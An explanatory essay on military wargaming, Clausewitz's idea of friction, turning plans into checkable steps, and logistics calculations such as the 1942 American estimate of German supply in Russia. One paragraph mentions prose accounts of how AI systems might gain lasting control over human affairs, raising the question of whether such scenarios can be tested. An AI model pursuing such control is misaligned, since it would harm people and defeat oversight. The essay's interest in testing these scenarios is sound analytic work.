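# Military wargaming and friction: testing plans in concrete detail, and what this suggests for AI scenarios

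## Friction, and why militaries test plans before using them

In a wargame, people on opposing sides play out a conflict without real forces, making decisions and facing the consequences. Armed forces use wargames, along with field exercises, guided discussions and rehearsals, to find the faults in a plan before lives depend on it. The faults are often mundane. A plan with a clear purpose and a sensible outline can still need ships that do not exist, or an order that nobody present has the authority to give.

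The British Army found a fault of this kind in 1905, when Major General J. M. Grierson ran a five-month game of a war between Germany and France. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017), the Admiralty had expected to carry the army across the Channel in seven days with 42 ships. In the game, only 22 ships were operating by the tenth day, and the crossing took 34 days, too late to save France. The handbook credits the game with many consequences, some of them doubtful, such as the Entente Cordiale, which Britain and France had signed the year before. The shipping result is telling even without them, because someone reading that the army would cross in seven days had no particular reason to question the figure until they had to find the ships.

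### Clausewitz's idea of friction

Military writers usually explain this gap between plans and events as friction, a term from Carl von Clausewitz's *On War*. Clausewitz, a Prussian general of the Napoleonic Wars, meant the many small difficulties that add up and make real war harder than war on paper. Everything in war is simple, he wrote, "but the simplest thing is difficult". He knew fighting at first hand, having come under fire at least 36 times according to Samuels (2020), *The "Finely-Honed Blade"*.

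Clausewitz's main illustration of friction is a traveller who, towards evening, expects to finish the last two stages of his journey, four or five leagues on a good road with fresh horses at each station. At the last station but one he finds no horses, or bad ones. The country turns hilly, the roads are poor, night falls, and he is glad to reach the next station at all and find a miserable bed there. Nobody tried to stop him, and he could have coped with any one of these troubles. Like every traveller, he knew such things happen, but he had not allowed for them that evening.

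Garard (2023), in *Reconsidering Clausewitz on Friction*, retells the story with a flight. The incoming aircraft is late, the gate changes, maintenance takes a while, and then the airline cancels the flight because the delays have used up the hours the crew may work. Her version shows more clearly than the one with post-horses that small delays can add up until they cross a limit and the journey can't happen at all.

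Clausewitz argued that an army is harder to direct than it looks on paper because every part of it is made up of individuals. A planner may assume that a battalion will move once its capable commander receives the order, but even the least important soldier can cause a delay. Friction can therefore arise anywhere in an army, rather than at a few points as in an engine, and chance can affect it everywhere. Fog can hide the enemy, keep a battery from firing and hold up a report to the general. Rain can turn a three-hour march into an eight-hour one and leave the cavalry stuck in mud.

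Clausewitz gave no numbers, but a simple calculation shows how small difficulties can make a plan likely to fail. Suppose a plan has twenty steps, all of which must succeed, and each has an independent 95 per cent chance of success. The chance that the whole plan succeeds is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent. This figure is only an illustration, because real steps are not independent (one flooded road delays many units) and commanders improvise around failures. Still, a reader who checks such a plan one step at a time will approve every step and may not notice that the plan as a whole is likely to fail.

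Clausewitz is not quite consistent about the sources of friction. *Fifty Shades of Friction* (Clodfelter, 2016) uses his best-known list, the four elements that make up the climate of war: danger, exertion, uncertainty and chance. Frightened people judge badly, tired people move slowly, reports arrive late or wrong, and the weather is unpredictable. At the end of Book I, Clausewitz instead groups danger, exertion and information with friction in a narrow sense, and calls the total a "general friction". An earlier list, which he wrote for the Prussian crown prince, has eight causes. Garard notes that supply is one of them, and that Clausewitz blamed it above all for the unwieldiness of the whole military machine.

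Friction is different from the enemy's deliberate opposition. A column of lorries can't cross a river if the bridge collapses or if enemy engineers blow it up, but an enemy who has destroyed one bridge will then look for the next thing the column depends on. Garard treats friction as a condition of acting in war, which an adversary can make worse but cannot create at will. Pournelle's *Does it Matter if You Call it a Wargame?* draws a similar line for practical purposes, separating weather, washed-out roads, accidents and missed messages from a thinking opponent. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* instead counts an active adversary as one kind of friction among several. The narrower sense, which excludes the enemy, is more useful for testing plans, because a plan can fail with no enemy in sight, and a planner can look for that sort of failure first and with fairly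 little effort.

Lack of information is only one part of friction. Samuels uses three gaps identified by Stephen Bungay, a writer on strategy. Commanders know less than they would like, their units do something other than what they intended, and actions have effects that nobody expected, even when units carry them out exactly. Better reconnaissance narrows the first gap but may do little for the other two. A general with a perfect picture of both armies could still have a battalion arrive five hours late in the rain. Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, likewise argues that even the right decision does not guarantee success, because thousands of small chance events are beyond any one decision maker's control.

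Preparing for friction with a tabletop exercise is difficult if Clausewitz was right that nobody can learn it from theory. The only remedy he knew was an army's habituation to war, which he admitted a commander cannot always have. But he also compared the good theorist to a swimming teacher who teaches strokes on dry land. The strokes look ludicrous to people who forget about the water, but they are the ones a swimmer needs.

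A game cannot reproduce fear or exhaustion, and Clausewitz ranked danger and physical effort as perhaps the greatest causes of friction. Rubel quotes the American admiral Arleigh Burke as saying that nobody can duplicate the strain on a commander in combat. But a game can reproduce distance, loading time, missing ships and late reports. It can also introduce chance through dice or event cards, and the UK Ministry of Defence recommends including random events such as bad weather and mechanical breakdown.

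### Games, exercises and rehearsals

Wargamers call the friendly side Blue, the opposing side Red and the control group that runs the game White. *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004) follows this convention and adds Green for neutrals. Players always make Blue's decisions, while either players or White may make Red's. In free play, a side may choose its own actions and nobody has fixed the result in advance.

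Four kinds of event are easy to confuse. Suppose that a brigade has to cross a river.

In a *tabletop exercise*, officers from the brigade, the engineers and the local police meet with a facilitator and say what they would each do as a scenario unfolds. They may find that the engineers and the police each expect the other to close the road. Pournelle thinks these sessions are mainly valuable because they bring separate organisations together to settle who has jurisdiction and authority. Rubel describes a real discovery of this kind at an event he calls a game. A state emergency agency learned that it had to request federal help formally in a disaster, when it had assumed the help would come automatically.

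In a *rehearsal*, the people who will carry out the crossing walk through it in order, perhaps on a sketch map, and can discover that two units are due at the same ramp at the same hour. In an *exercise*, real staffs or forces practise or test their tasks. Engineers might build the bridge while someone times them. Some exercises put no troops in the field. FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions*, a course page from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, includes a "functional" type in which managers and staff work in real time while the organisers usually only simulate the movement of people and equipment.

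In a *wargame* nobody goes near the river, and Red decides when and where to attack the crossing. Weuve and colleagues use the definition from Peter Perla, the analyst who wrote *The Art of Wargaming*. He defines a wargame as a model of warfare that involves no actual forces, in which the decisions of players representing the opposing sides affect events and are affected by them. A computer simulation that runs by itself doesn't meet this definition because it has no players. A conversation in which nobody has to commit to anything doesn't meet it either. The NATO handbook adds that exercises generally evaluate how well people follow their training, plans and orders, while a wargame encourages them to make their own decisions.

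Sources disagree about whether tabletop exercises are wargames. GAO's *Defense Analysis* (2023), a report by the US Congress's audit office on Pentagon wargaming, describes them as a type of structured wargame. Pournelle does not count them as wargames, because Red does not have full freedom of action and nobody works out how effective any action would be. His case is stronger, at least when the word is used as evidence that a concept has been tested. A sponsor who says his staff have "wargamed" a concept implies that an opponent tried to defeat it, which is false if they only talked it through.

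### The Prussian Kriegsspiel

The modern wargame comes from Prussia. According to *German War Gaming* (Vego, 2012), Georg Leopold von Reisswitz, a civil official in Breslau, devised a game in 1811 that was played on a sand table with modelled terrain, with neither side knowing the other's moves. His son, an army lieutenant, published improved rules in 1824. He replaced the sand table with a 1:8,000 map and coloured the two sides red and blue. Players gave written orders to umpires, who moved the troops and calculated losses, which left little to argue over. Karl von Müffling, chief of the Prussian general staff, exclaimed that this was not a game but training for war, and a royal decree told every regiment to play it regularly. Many officers disliked it at first, and Vego adds that directors who did not understand it often ran it mechanically. After Prussia defeated France in 1871, the Austrian,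 Russian, British, French, Italian, American and Japanese armed forces gradually adopted the German style.

### Rubel's ladder

Wargames differ widely in how much of war they try to represent. Robert Rubel, who worked on wargaming at the US Naval War College, sorted them into five levels in an essay that Weuve and colleagues include as an appendix.

The lowest level is the movement of one's own forces, with no enemy yet. Officers push blocks across a table to represent ships, or lay out rocks for platoons, and look at where everything is at each stage of a manoeuvre. Rubel concedes that Perla and others would not call this a true wargame, but it is still productive. Knowledgeable planners who put together a map, a list of forces, a directive and a scenario are likely to notice connections between geography, time and supply that they would otherwise have missed. Grierson's 34 days is a finding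 of this sort. The US Navy presumably hoped for many similar findings from a game on contested logistics that GAO observed in May 2022, which had more than 200 participants from over 40 organisations.

The second level adds outcomes against an enemy. Wargamers use dice, a computer model or an umpire's judgement to determine what happens when the forces meet, a process they call adjudication. Many studies stop here and run a computer model repeatedly to look for patterns. The third level adds the players' decisions, often made with only partial information about the results so far, and a number of experts consider this the minimum for a wargame. At the fourth level, commanders and staffs in separate places use e-mail, chat and conferencing to try to build a shared awareness of the situation. The fifth level simulates the behaviour of the wide-area networks that connect them, which no disciplined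 wargame had yet done when Rubel wrote in about 2003.

The order matters because each level takes its inputs from the ones below it. If Blue's forces move in ways that no real force could, the assessment of their clash with Red is invalid, and the players then base careful decisions on events that could not have occurred. Pournelle gives the example of a game in which refuelling aircraft delivered the same amount of fuel however far they had flown from their base. A real tanker burns more of its load the farther it flies, so it has less to deliver. That single error at the lowest level exaggerated the effect of air power in the results, and the participants went home with the same exaggerated impression.

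The levels of a wargame above a faulty bottom level can still be useful, and Rubel's later article gives an example. When players in separate cells pass real messages under real procedures, the command and control is real, even though the battle is not. An observer can learn how long a staff takes to issue an order, even if the game misrepresents the tankers. But the observer can't learn whether the plan would work, which is usually what the sponsor wanted to know.

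A careful reader with a map and a pencil can do some of the work of the lowest level alone, but few do. Armed forces have developed procedures to make someone do it and then go further. They write the plan out as dated steps, count its lorries, attack its assumptions, play it against an opponent and rehearse it with the people who must carry it out. What does each of these reveal that reading the plan does not? The question has recently become relevant to AI as well. Plans for deploying advanced AI are largely written as prose, as are accounts of how AI systems might gain lasting control over human affairs against people's will. It is much less clear whether anyone can test these in the same way, from the lowest level up.

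## Writing a plan as steps that can be checked

A staff, the group of officers who plan for a commander, usually starts from a one-sentence mission statement. The U.S. Army's *ATP 5-0.2-1* (2020), a reference guide for staffs, divides this statement into who acts, what they must do, when, where and why. In one of its examples, a parachute regiment seizes an airport by the third hour of the operation so that more troops can land there. That sentence is too general to show whether the plan lacks an aircraft it needs. The staff still has to develop a course of action, which is one complete way of carrying out the mission, set out so that the commander can compare it with others.

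Planners work backwards. They first choose the task that will directly accomplish the mission and the unit to do it. Then they work out what must be true before that unit can start, and give other units the job of making it true. The U.S. Army suggests putting each available unit on a sticky note and moving it from a pool onto a sketch of the ground, so that planners don't forget any. Using one note per unit also keeps planners from putting a unit in two places at once, which is an easy mistake to make in a written plan.

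For each step, the plan should state who acts, with what, where, by when, after which other step, and how anyone will know the step is complete. Planners find the last especially hard. According to the U.S. Army's *Defining Conditions for Success*, staffs and commanders struggle to set clear triggers for the next action, and a search of the Army's planning manual for "setting conditions" produced only two matches. Suppose a plan lets engineers start building a bridge once the far bank is "secure". The infantry may think this means nobody is shooting at them, while the engineers think it means no enemy gun can reach the bridge. A better trigger would name something a person on the spot can see and report.

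### A river crossing in one sentence and in nine steps

The following example is invented. A brigade, a force of a few thousand soldiers, has this plan: *2nd Brigade crosses the river Lenn at Hallow overnight and takes the ridge beyond it before dawn, at 0545, so that the rest of the division can follow.* The sentence has a who, a what, a when, a where and a why, and it sounds reasonable. As steps, the plan looks like this:

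| Step | Who, with what | Task and place | Time | After step | Complete when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scouts, four small boats | Check both banks at Hallow | 2000–2130 | – | Scouts report firm ground and no enemy |
| 2 | Infantry battalion, 30 assault boats | Cross and hold the far bank | 2200–2330 | 1 | Infantry hold both road junctions beyond the river |
| 3 | Military police | Mark the roads to the bridge site and post guides | 2200–0130 | 1 | Every guide answers a radio check |
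| 4 | Engineer company, one floating bridge | Build the bridge at Hallow | 2330–0200 | 2 | A loaded lorry crosses and returns |
| 5 | Tank battalion, 90 vehicles | Cross the bridge to a wood | 0200–0330 | 3, 4 | Last vehicle passes the police post on the far bank |
| 6 | Infantry battalion's drivers, 60 armoured carriers | Cross the bridge to join the infantry | 0230–0330 | 3, 4 | Last carrier passes the same post |
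| 7 | Tank battalion | Form up in the wood | 0330–0415 | 5 | Every company reports ready |
| 8 | Infantry battalion | Board the carriers beside the wood | 0330–0415 | 6 | Every company reports ready |
| 9 | Both battalions | Attack the ridge | 0415–0530 | 7, 8 | Infantry report from the crest |

The bridge can carry one vehicle a minute. The tank battalion needs 90 minutes to cross and the carriers need an hour. Each step allows exactly that much time, so an officer checking either one alone would approve it. But together, steps 5 and 6 require 150 vehicles to cross between 0200 and 0330, when only 90 can. This is easy to miss in the one-sentence version of the plan, because the infantry crossed in boats before midnight. Most people picturing the plan would think of them as already over the river and forget that their carriers are still on the near side.

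The brigade can't get all 150 vehicles across until 0430. Changing their order doesn't help, because the attack needs both columns. With 45 minutes to get ready and 75 for the attack, the brigade takes the ridge at 0630, in daylight and 45 minutes late. The commander could start everything an hour earlier if the night is long enough, ask the division for a second bridge, or attack on time with the 90 vehicles that matter most. These plans have different drawbacks, and it is much better to choose between them the day before than on the approach road at 0230.

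### The five tests

Armies screen courses of action with five tests. The US Army asks whether a plan is suitable, feasible, acceptable, distinguishable and complete. US joint doctrine uses "adequate" instead of "suitable", and NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) uses "exclusivity" instead of "distinguishable".

A *suitable* plan accomplishes the mission. If the brigade crossed the river at a quiet bend ten kilometres to the south, it might lose no one and still fail this test, because the only road from there leads away from the ridge. To judge suitability, the U.S. Army also asks whether the plan is legal and ethical.

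A *feasible* plan is possible with the time, space and resources that the force is likely to have. The nine-step crossing fails this test by 60 vehicles. An *acceptable* plan is worth the harm it is likely to cause. The infantry could attack the ridge on foot at 0330 without waiting for anyone, and might take it, but a commander who expected to lose half the battalion would probably refuse. NATO considers casualties, damage to civilian society and the likely media reaction when judging whether a plan is acceptable.

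Being *distinguishable* is a property of a set of plans. A staff does not give its commander a real choice by offering a bridge at Hallow or one 300 metres downstream.

The sources differ most on what makes a plan *complete*. NATO asks whether it answers when, who, what, why, where and, to a limited extent, how. The one-sentence plan for the crossing would pass a loose reading of that test. The U.S. Army wants a plan to cover the critical aspects of the solution from start to finish, and the Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process* calls for all the tasks. Either standard would exclude a plan in which nobody builds the bridge. Even the nine steps are incomplete, since none assigns anyone to bring wounded soldiers back over a bridge full of traffic going the other way.

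Under NATO doctrine, if a plan fails any test, staffs must adjust or reject it before the commander sees it. For the US Marines, a plan that passes must then meet the commander's own criteria. The Marine Corps University's *COA War Game* gives many examples, including speed, limits on casualties and political considerations.

Some of the answers these tests rely on are close to guesses. The U.S. Army gives historical planning ratios for judging whether an attack is feasible, such as three attackers to one defender for a deliberate attack and 18 to one for the leading element of a penetration. But it concedes that comparisons of combat power are "subjective at best", because morale, leadership and the state of the equipment are hard to measure. A staff whose force falls short of the ratio can ask for more forces, accept more risk elsewhere, or carry out tasks one after another instead of all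 at once. The last option needs no extra troops, but it takes time that the brigade at Hallow does not have.

### The staff wargame

The staff then plays the plan through. This wargame is looser than the kind Perla defined, because it usually has no independent opposing players. The officers who wrote the plan play their own side, and their intelligence officer plays the enemy. The U.S. Army asks the planners not to defend a plan just because they wrote it, or get frustrated when the intelligence officer plays the enemy well.

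The leader has to choose which events to play, because the process is slow. The U.S. Army estimates that a moderately trained staff needs 30 to 45 minutes to describe the starting positions, another 30 to 45 for the first turn, and 30 for each later turn. In three hours, the staff can play four or five turns. A brigade's turn usually covers six to eight hours, so those turns represent 24 to 40 hours of fighting. NATO would ideally play each plan against both the enemy's most likely course of action and the most dangerous one. Testing three plans this way would take six three-hour sessions, or 18 hours. A staff with less time plays only the events on which the plan depends, such as the crossing.

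Each turn consists of an action, a reaction and a counteraction, and the side with the initiative acts first. Suppose the invented brigade starts a turn at 0200, when the tanks begin to cross the bridge. An officer speaks for each unit and describes its task, purpose, actions, orders and reports. The intelligence officer, playing the enemy, reacts by shelling the bridge at 0220, with 20 vehicles across and the rest queued on the approach road. For the counteraction, the staff revises its own move. The vehicles will now wait in scattered woods and come forward in groups of ten, and the brigade's artillery will be ready to fire on the enemy's guns. The leader, perhaps using a calculator that estimates relative strength and casualties, then rules that the shelling closes the bridge for 40 minutes, and the next turn starts from that result.

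In this sequence the staff revises its move after seeing the enemy's, and the enemy has no chance to respond to the revision. The roles reverse when the enemy is attacking, but even then the U.S. Army lets the intelligence officer adjust the enemy's plan but not improve it. These rules suit the stated purpose, which is for officers to repair their own plan, but they also make winning such a game weak evidence that the plan would work.

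NATO treats wargame results as data points about risk and opportunity that neither validate nor invalidate a course of action. The U.S. Army, however, tells staffs to reject a plan that fails any of the five tests during the game. NATO's caution is right for results that depend on judgement, such as whether the shelling closes the bridge for 40 minutes or four hours. But 150 vehicles cannot get through in 90 minutes whoever plays the enemy, and a staff that finds this out has good reason to change the plan.

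### The synchronisation matrix

A recorder enters each turn in a synchronisation matrix, a table of units against time. The U.S. Army's sample for a brigade has about forty rows, including weather, enemy units and civilian reaction, and divides every turn into action, reaction and counteraction. A much smaller matrix for the invented crossing, before anyone has corrected the plan, might look like this:

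| | 2200–2330 | 2330–0200 | 0200–0330 | 0330–0415 | 0415–0530 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infantry battalion | Crosses in boats | Holds far bank | Carriers cross from 0230 | Boards carriers | Attacks |
| Tank battalion | Waits | Waits | Crosses | Forms up | Attacks |
| Engineer company | Brings bridge forward | Builds bridge | Runs bridge | Runs bridge | Runs bridge |
| Bridge | – | Not open | 150 vehicles due, room for 90 | Free | Free |
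| Expected enemy action | Patrols far bank | Discovers crossing | Shells bridge | Moves reserve to ridge | Counterattacks |

The staff can read along a row to check that a unit has time to finish one job before it starts the next, and down a column to see what everyone needs at the same moment. The clash is obvious here because the bridge has its own row. The U.S. Army's sample has no row for a bridge or a road, so officers who copied it would have to notice the clash by comparing two units' rows.

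The U.S. Army also recommends labelling turns with clock times, because "the third hour of the operation" or "phase two" can mean different things to different people. It advises against filling in the matrix before the game. If someone later changes the plan and forgets to update a related cell, the outdated entry will look like a decision.

### Belts, avenues and boxes

Staffs also save time by dividing up the ground, and the method they choose affects which faults they can find. The U.S. Army describes three methods.

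In the *belt* method, the staff divides the area into strips that run across its full width and plays them in sequence. The brigade might use the near bank, the river and the ridge. The staff can then consider all the forces that affect an event together, and the U.S. Army recommends the method for phased operations such as crossings. A staff in a hurry may use no more than three belts, which need not touch. If there are gaps between the belts, nobody plays that ground, so a column that would lose an hour there still starts the next belt on time in the wargame.

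The *avenue-in-depth* method follows one line of approach at a time, beginning with the most important. It suits attacks, and defences in which the terrain prevents units from helping each other. But if the tanks and the carriers came by different roads, the staff could miss the clash at Hallow. They would follow the tanks over the bridge before starting on the carriers, and might not notice that both were due to cross at the same hour.

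The *box* method isolates one critical place, such as a crossing site or a landing zone, and works best when time is short. A box around the bridge would reveal the clash quickly, but it would not show whether the tanks can reach the bridge by 0200. The staff would miss a traffic jam ten kilometres back, because it assumes that units can handle most of what happens outside the box and has to assume their positions when the event begins.

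NATO divides a wargame by phase, by area or by decisive condition, which is a state the force must bring about to reach its objective. It warns that playing by phase can draw a staff into tactical discussion and focus it on one phase, while playing by area is slow and allows little interaction between areas. Playing by decisive condition takes less time and tests the synchronisation matrix, but the staff may neglect the enemy's most likely or most dangerous plan. A staff with only a few hours could combine methods by playing a box around the bridge and then following each column along its road to the box.

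### How much detail is enough

A brigade's usual six-hour turn would have hidden the clash at Hallow. The bridge can carry 360 vehicles between 0200 and 0800, so a matrix with a single column for that period would show the tanks and the carriers both crossing with plenty of room. Planners therefore need short time steps wherever several units depend on the same scarce resource, and can use longer ones elsewhere.

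Under the U.S. Army's rule, a staff assigns tasks to units one level down and counts assets two levels down. A brigade staff therefore assigns tasks to battalions, counts companies and leaves platoons to the battalions.

More detail than this has drawbacks. The U.S. Army acknowledges that wargaming can overwhelm a staff until it loses sight of the problem, and suggests spending only a third of the available time on the base plan and the rest on alternatives and follow-on operations. Too much detail also takes decisions away from people who will know more when they have to act. *Planning to Win the Tactical Level Fights* (From the Green Notebook, 2022) quotes Army doctrine that the graphics accompanying orders should control activities that need synchronising without constraining subordinates' freedom of action. At Hallow, the brigade should fix the order of crossing to the minute, but it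 has no reason to prescribe the order in which companies climb the ridge.

The U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (2026), a paper on planning for large-scale combat, judges a plan by whether it helps people act effectively when something unforeseen happens. If a tank breaks down on the bridge at 0240, an officer with only a list of times will know that the column is late. An officer who has seen how the steps depend on each other will also know that the whole attack is waiting for the bridge, and may decide to push the tank into the river.

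## Calculating whether supplies and transport are enough

The crossing at Hallow failed on paper because 150 vehicles had to cross a bridge with room for 90. Supply planners look for the same mismatch on a larger scale by comparing what a force will use with what its transport can deliver.

The requirement is the number of units multiplied by what each uses in a day and by the number of days. The capacity is the number of lorries or trains multiplied by the load each carries and the trips each makes, minus what the transport uses. Suppose the division that follows the brigade over the Lenn expects three days of fighting and seven quiet ones. It uses 1,200 tonnes a day in the fighting and 300 a day afterwards, a total of 5,700 tonnes. Its 100 lorries carry five tonnes each and make two trips a day, so they can deliver 1,000 tonnes a day, or perhaps 990 after their own fuel. Over ten days that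 comes to 9,900 tonnes, far more than the division needs. But on each day of fighting the division is 210 tonnes short, so it will run low on shells during the battle unless someone has stacked 630 tonnes near the front beforehand.

Planners therefore compare the two figures for each period and each place, because shells are no use on the wrong side of a river. A total for the whole operation can hide a shortage, just as the six-hour column hid the clash at the bridge. The US armed forces ran into mismatches between troops and transport in Nifty Nugget, a 1978 mobilisation exercise. If planners write only that the division "will be resupplied", they are relying on what wargamers call a hand wave, a step assumed to succeed without anyone having shown that it could.

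### Why supply by road falls off with distance

Armies seemed unable to support themselves by lorry more than about 500 miles from their bases, and fuel was not the main reason. Martin van Creveld, whose *Supplying War* (1977) is a classic history of military logistics, calculated that a five-ton lorry of the Second World War carrying only fuel could drive at least 5,000 miles. The historian H. G. W. Davie discusses these figures in *Efficiency of transport on Military Roads* and attributes the gap mostly to time. A lorry that takes six days over a round trip delivers a sixth as much per day as one that returns the same evening.

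Alex Vershinin, a US Army officer, gives a simple version of this calculation in *Feeding the Bear* (War on the Rocks, 2021). A lorry takes an hour to load and an hour to unload, and averages 45 miles an hour. If the troops are 45 miles away, a round trip takes four hours, and the crew can make three in a twelve-hour working day. At 90 miles they can make two, and at 180 miles only one. An army with just enough lorries to supply its troops at 45 miles can therefore deliver only two-thirds of what they need at 90 miles, and one-third at 180.

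The German army of the Second World War had a formula for this in a secret annex to its supply manual:

L = (14 − 2X) × 225 × Y × Z

L is the day's work in tonne-kilometres, meaning tonnes delivered multiplied by the distance. There are 14 working hours in the day, and each of the X loaded journeys costs two of them for loading and unloading. The 225 stands for a column with a 30-tonne load that moves at 15 km/h and spends half its driving time coming back empty. Y is the number of columns, and Z is the state of the roads, from 0.7 for forest tracks to 2.5 for state highways. Two columns on average roads have these choices:

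| Loaded journeys a day | Hours left for driving | Tonnes delivered | Distance from the depot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 60 | 90 km |
| 2 | 10 | 120 | 37.5 km |
| 3 | 8 | 180 | 20 km |

Doubling the delivery cuts the distance by more than half, because the second journey adds two hours at the loading points. The type of road matters almost as much, since the 90 km in the first row becomes 225 km on a state highway or 63 km on a forest track.

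An army can deliver more supplies by sending more lorries only until the road is full. After that it needs bigger lorries or a second road. A British army handbook of 1941 allowed 200 vehicles an hour past any point, with wide gaps between them in case of air attack. At that rate, 2,400 lorries can pass in a twelve-hour day, in a column 120 miles long.

Vershinin applied his sum to the Russian army in November 2021, three months before it invaded Ukraine. The supply brigade of a Russian field army had 150 general cargo trucks on paper, and replacing one volley from all of that army's rocket launchers would take 56 to 90 truckloads. He concluded that Russian forces could not advance more than about 90 miles (145 km) beyond their depots without a pause. The Bulwark's *Russia's Logistical Nightmare Will Keep Getting Worse* quotes a thread from early in the invasion in which the historian Phillips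 O'Brien noted that only one Russian thrust, from Sumy towards Kyiv, had gone well past 140 km. That fits the prediction, though Ukrainian resistance also had a lot to do with where the Russians stopped. A Modern War Institute reassessment added that such difficulties were unlikely to be fatal to the invasion, since armies have overcome them before, and that even the US Army had to pause in Iraq in 2003. The sum gives the distance at which an army must stop and build new depots. The army can then resume its advance, unless the enemy has made better use of the pause.

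### The American estimate of German supply in Russia

In the winter of 1941–42, the United States needed to know whether Germany could defeat the Soviet Union in 1942. The German offensive had stopped just short of Moscow, at the end of supply lines almost a thousand miles longer than in June. If transport had already held the Germans back in 1941, it would probably hold them back more in 1942. The question went to the Research and Analysis Branch of the Office of the Coordinator of Information, a new agency that soon became part of the Office of Strategic Services. The branch issued a 166-page report in March 1942. About twenty years later, the CIA's *The Eastern Front at the Turning Point* checked the report against German records.

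The analysts had very little information. They estimated German troop strength partly by reconstructing the campaign, day by day and division by division, from the *New York Times*. Nobody in the US Army's ordnance department could tell them how much ammunition different kinds of fighting would use.

They began with the requirement. They split the campaign into eight periods and three sectors, distinguished seven kinds of action from "inactive" to "heavy fighting", and counted how many days each type of division had spent on each. Then they worked out what a division would use on a day of each kind. An infantry division in heavy fighting came to 1,364 tons:

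| Category | Tons a day |
|---|---|
| Ammunition | 1,145.0 |
| Engineer stores and miscellaneous | 61.1 |
| Fuel | 49.9 |
| Forage for horses and livestock | 38.0 |
| Replacement vehicles and guns | 35.1 |
| Food | 33.8 |
| Clothing | 1.0 |

Most of these figures have little effect on the total, because ammunition makes up 84 per cent of it. The analysts took the ammunition figure from the US Army's "unit of fire", the number of rounds one weapon fires in an average day of active combat, and applied it to every German weapon. A 50 per cent error in the food figure would have changed the total by about one per cent, while the same error in the ammunition figure would have changed it by 42 per cent.

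To estimate rail capacity, they counted ten usable lines, six with double track and four with single. They allowed 45 trains a day on each double line and 15 on each single line as far as the major supply bases, a total of 330. They subtracted 55 trains a day for reserves, wounded, sick and men on leave, which left 275 for supplies. Each supply train carried 480 short tons, but the railway itself needed a fifth of that, leaving about 106,000 tons a day. They assumed fewer trains beyond the bases, with only 165 supply trains a day reaching the advanced railheads nearer the front.

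Comparing the two for each period and place gave the following, in thousands of tons a day:

| Period in 1941 | Bases: capacity | Bases: need | Railheads: capacity | Railheads: need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late July | 100 | 131 | no rail | no rail |
| Early to mid-August | 100 | 100 | 59 | 85 |
| Late August to late September | 100 | 112 | 59 | 95 |
| Late September to 20 October | 106 | 87 | 63 | 74 |
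| Late October | 106 | 77 | 63 | 65 |
| First half of November | 106 | 82 | 63 | 70 |

Lorries would have had to make up the difference. In the worst period, closing the gap beyond the bases would have taken 10,683 five-ton lorries, or 62 per cent of those the analysts thought available. They concluded that the Germans had suffered only local and temporary shortages in 1941, not a general one, and that the armies were building up stocks for the next push during the quiet spells at the front. They were more hesitant about 1942, suggesting that winter trouble on the railways might delay or weaken the spring offensives, especially in the north and centre.

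The calculation was roughly right. In 1942 the Germans launched no major offensive in the north or centre, and their offensive in the south began a month later than the earliest date the analysts had calculated.

The underlying figures were badly wrong. General Franz Halder, chief of the German army's general staff, recorded train arrivals in his diary. At the end of July 1941, only 30 or 40 supply trains a day were reaching the whole front. By 11 September the average had risen to 59. The American figure of 275 was more than four and a half times that average.

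The estimate of need was inflated too. The analysts assumed that the Germans had 195 divisions and five million men, when they had 141 divisions and 3.2 million men. They also assumed 430 tanks per armoured division instead of 210, and that the Germans replaced nearly everything they lost. The reviewer thinks this last assumption was probably the largest source of error, since the armies had fallen to about half their combat strength. The analysts estimated that the Germans used some 66,000 tons of ammunition a day in early August, while Halder's figures imply a little over 8,000. But some of their estimates were too low. They put fuel needs in late September at around 6,500 tons a day, when Halder wanted about 11,100.

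The conclusion survived because it depended on the ratio between need and capacity, and the analysts had overestimated both by a similar factor. An army that needs 100 tons and gets 90 is a tenth short, and multiplying both figures by four and a half doesn't change that. Knowing how the campaign went may have helped the analysts get the ratio about right. The German armies had fought their way to the outskirts of Moscow, so a calculation that showed a huge shortage would have looked wrong and sent the analysts back to their assumptions. Analysts can't check a calculation this way when the campaign hasn't happened yet.

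Anyone who used the separate figures could have been badly misled. Losing 20 trains a day to bombing or sabotage would barely have affected the Germans if they had 275, but would have cut their supplies by a third if they had 59. This mattered because the study led to further work on the Axis economies, and then to the selection of bombing targets. Within a few months American analysts had cut their estimates of ammunition use by about 60 per cent. Applying that cut to the August figure still leaves it at about three times Halder's.

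Halder's diary isn't fully reliable either. Megargee warns in *Rejecting Catastrophe* that Halder edited it heavily after the war. But Halder had more reason to make his opinions look better than to change his train counts, and other German railway figures are of the same order of magnitude.

### What the German planners calculated

The Germans had done their own calculation before Barbarossa, their invasion of the Soviet Union, with much better information about their own army. Davie reconstructs it in *The Influence of Railways on Military Operations in the Russo-German War 1941–1945* (2017). They raised the capacity of the army's reserve of long-distance heavy lorries from 19,000 to 60,000 tonnes, which gave about 9 million tonne-kilometres a day. The invading divisions needed 32,000 tonnes a day. Dividing 9 million by 32,000 gives about 280 km, which Davie rounds to 300. Beyond that distance,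 the lorries could not keep the whole force supplied.

Moscow was more than 1,000 km from the border, so the planners proposed to advance in two stages. The lorries would supply the first battles, near the frontier, while railway troops restored one double-track line behind each of the three army groups, carrying 24 trains a day. The railway troops would also build up new depots about 400 km forward; the central group's would be at Minsk. From these depots, the lorries would carry supplies another 400 km for a second decisive battle around Smolensk. By the planners' own figures, the lorries could deliver only 22,500 tonnes a day at that distance, about 70 per cent of what the force needed.

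The requirement of 32,000 tonnes was also low. It covered fuel, ammunition and some food and fodder, but no replacement men, horses or equipment. Later in the war, according to Davie, an army group needed 75 trains a day for normal operations, three times the planned number. At that rate, three army groups would have needed 225, fairly close to the American 275. The American figures therefore look more reasonable as an estimate of what a German army at full strength would have wanted. An army's needs depend partly on how much wear its commanders will accept, and in 1941 the German commanders planned to replace their losses after they had won.

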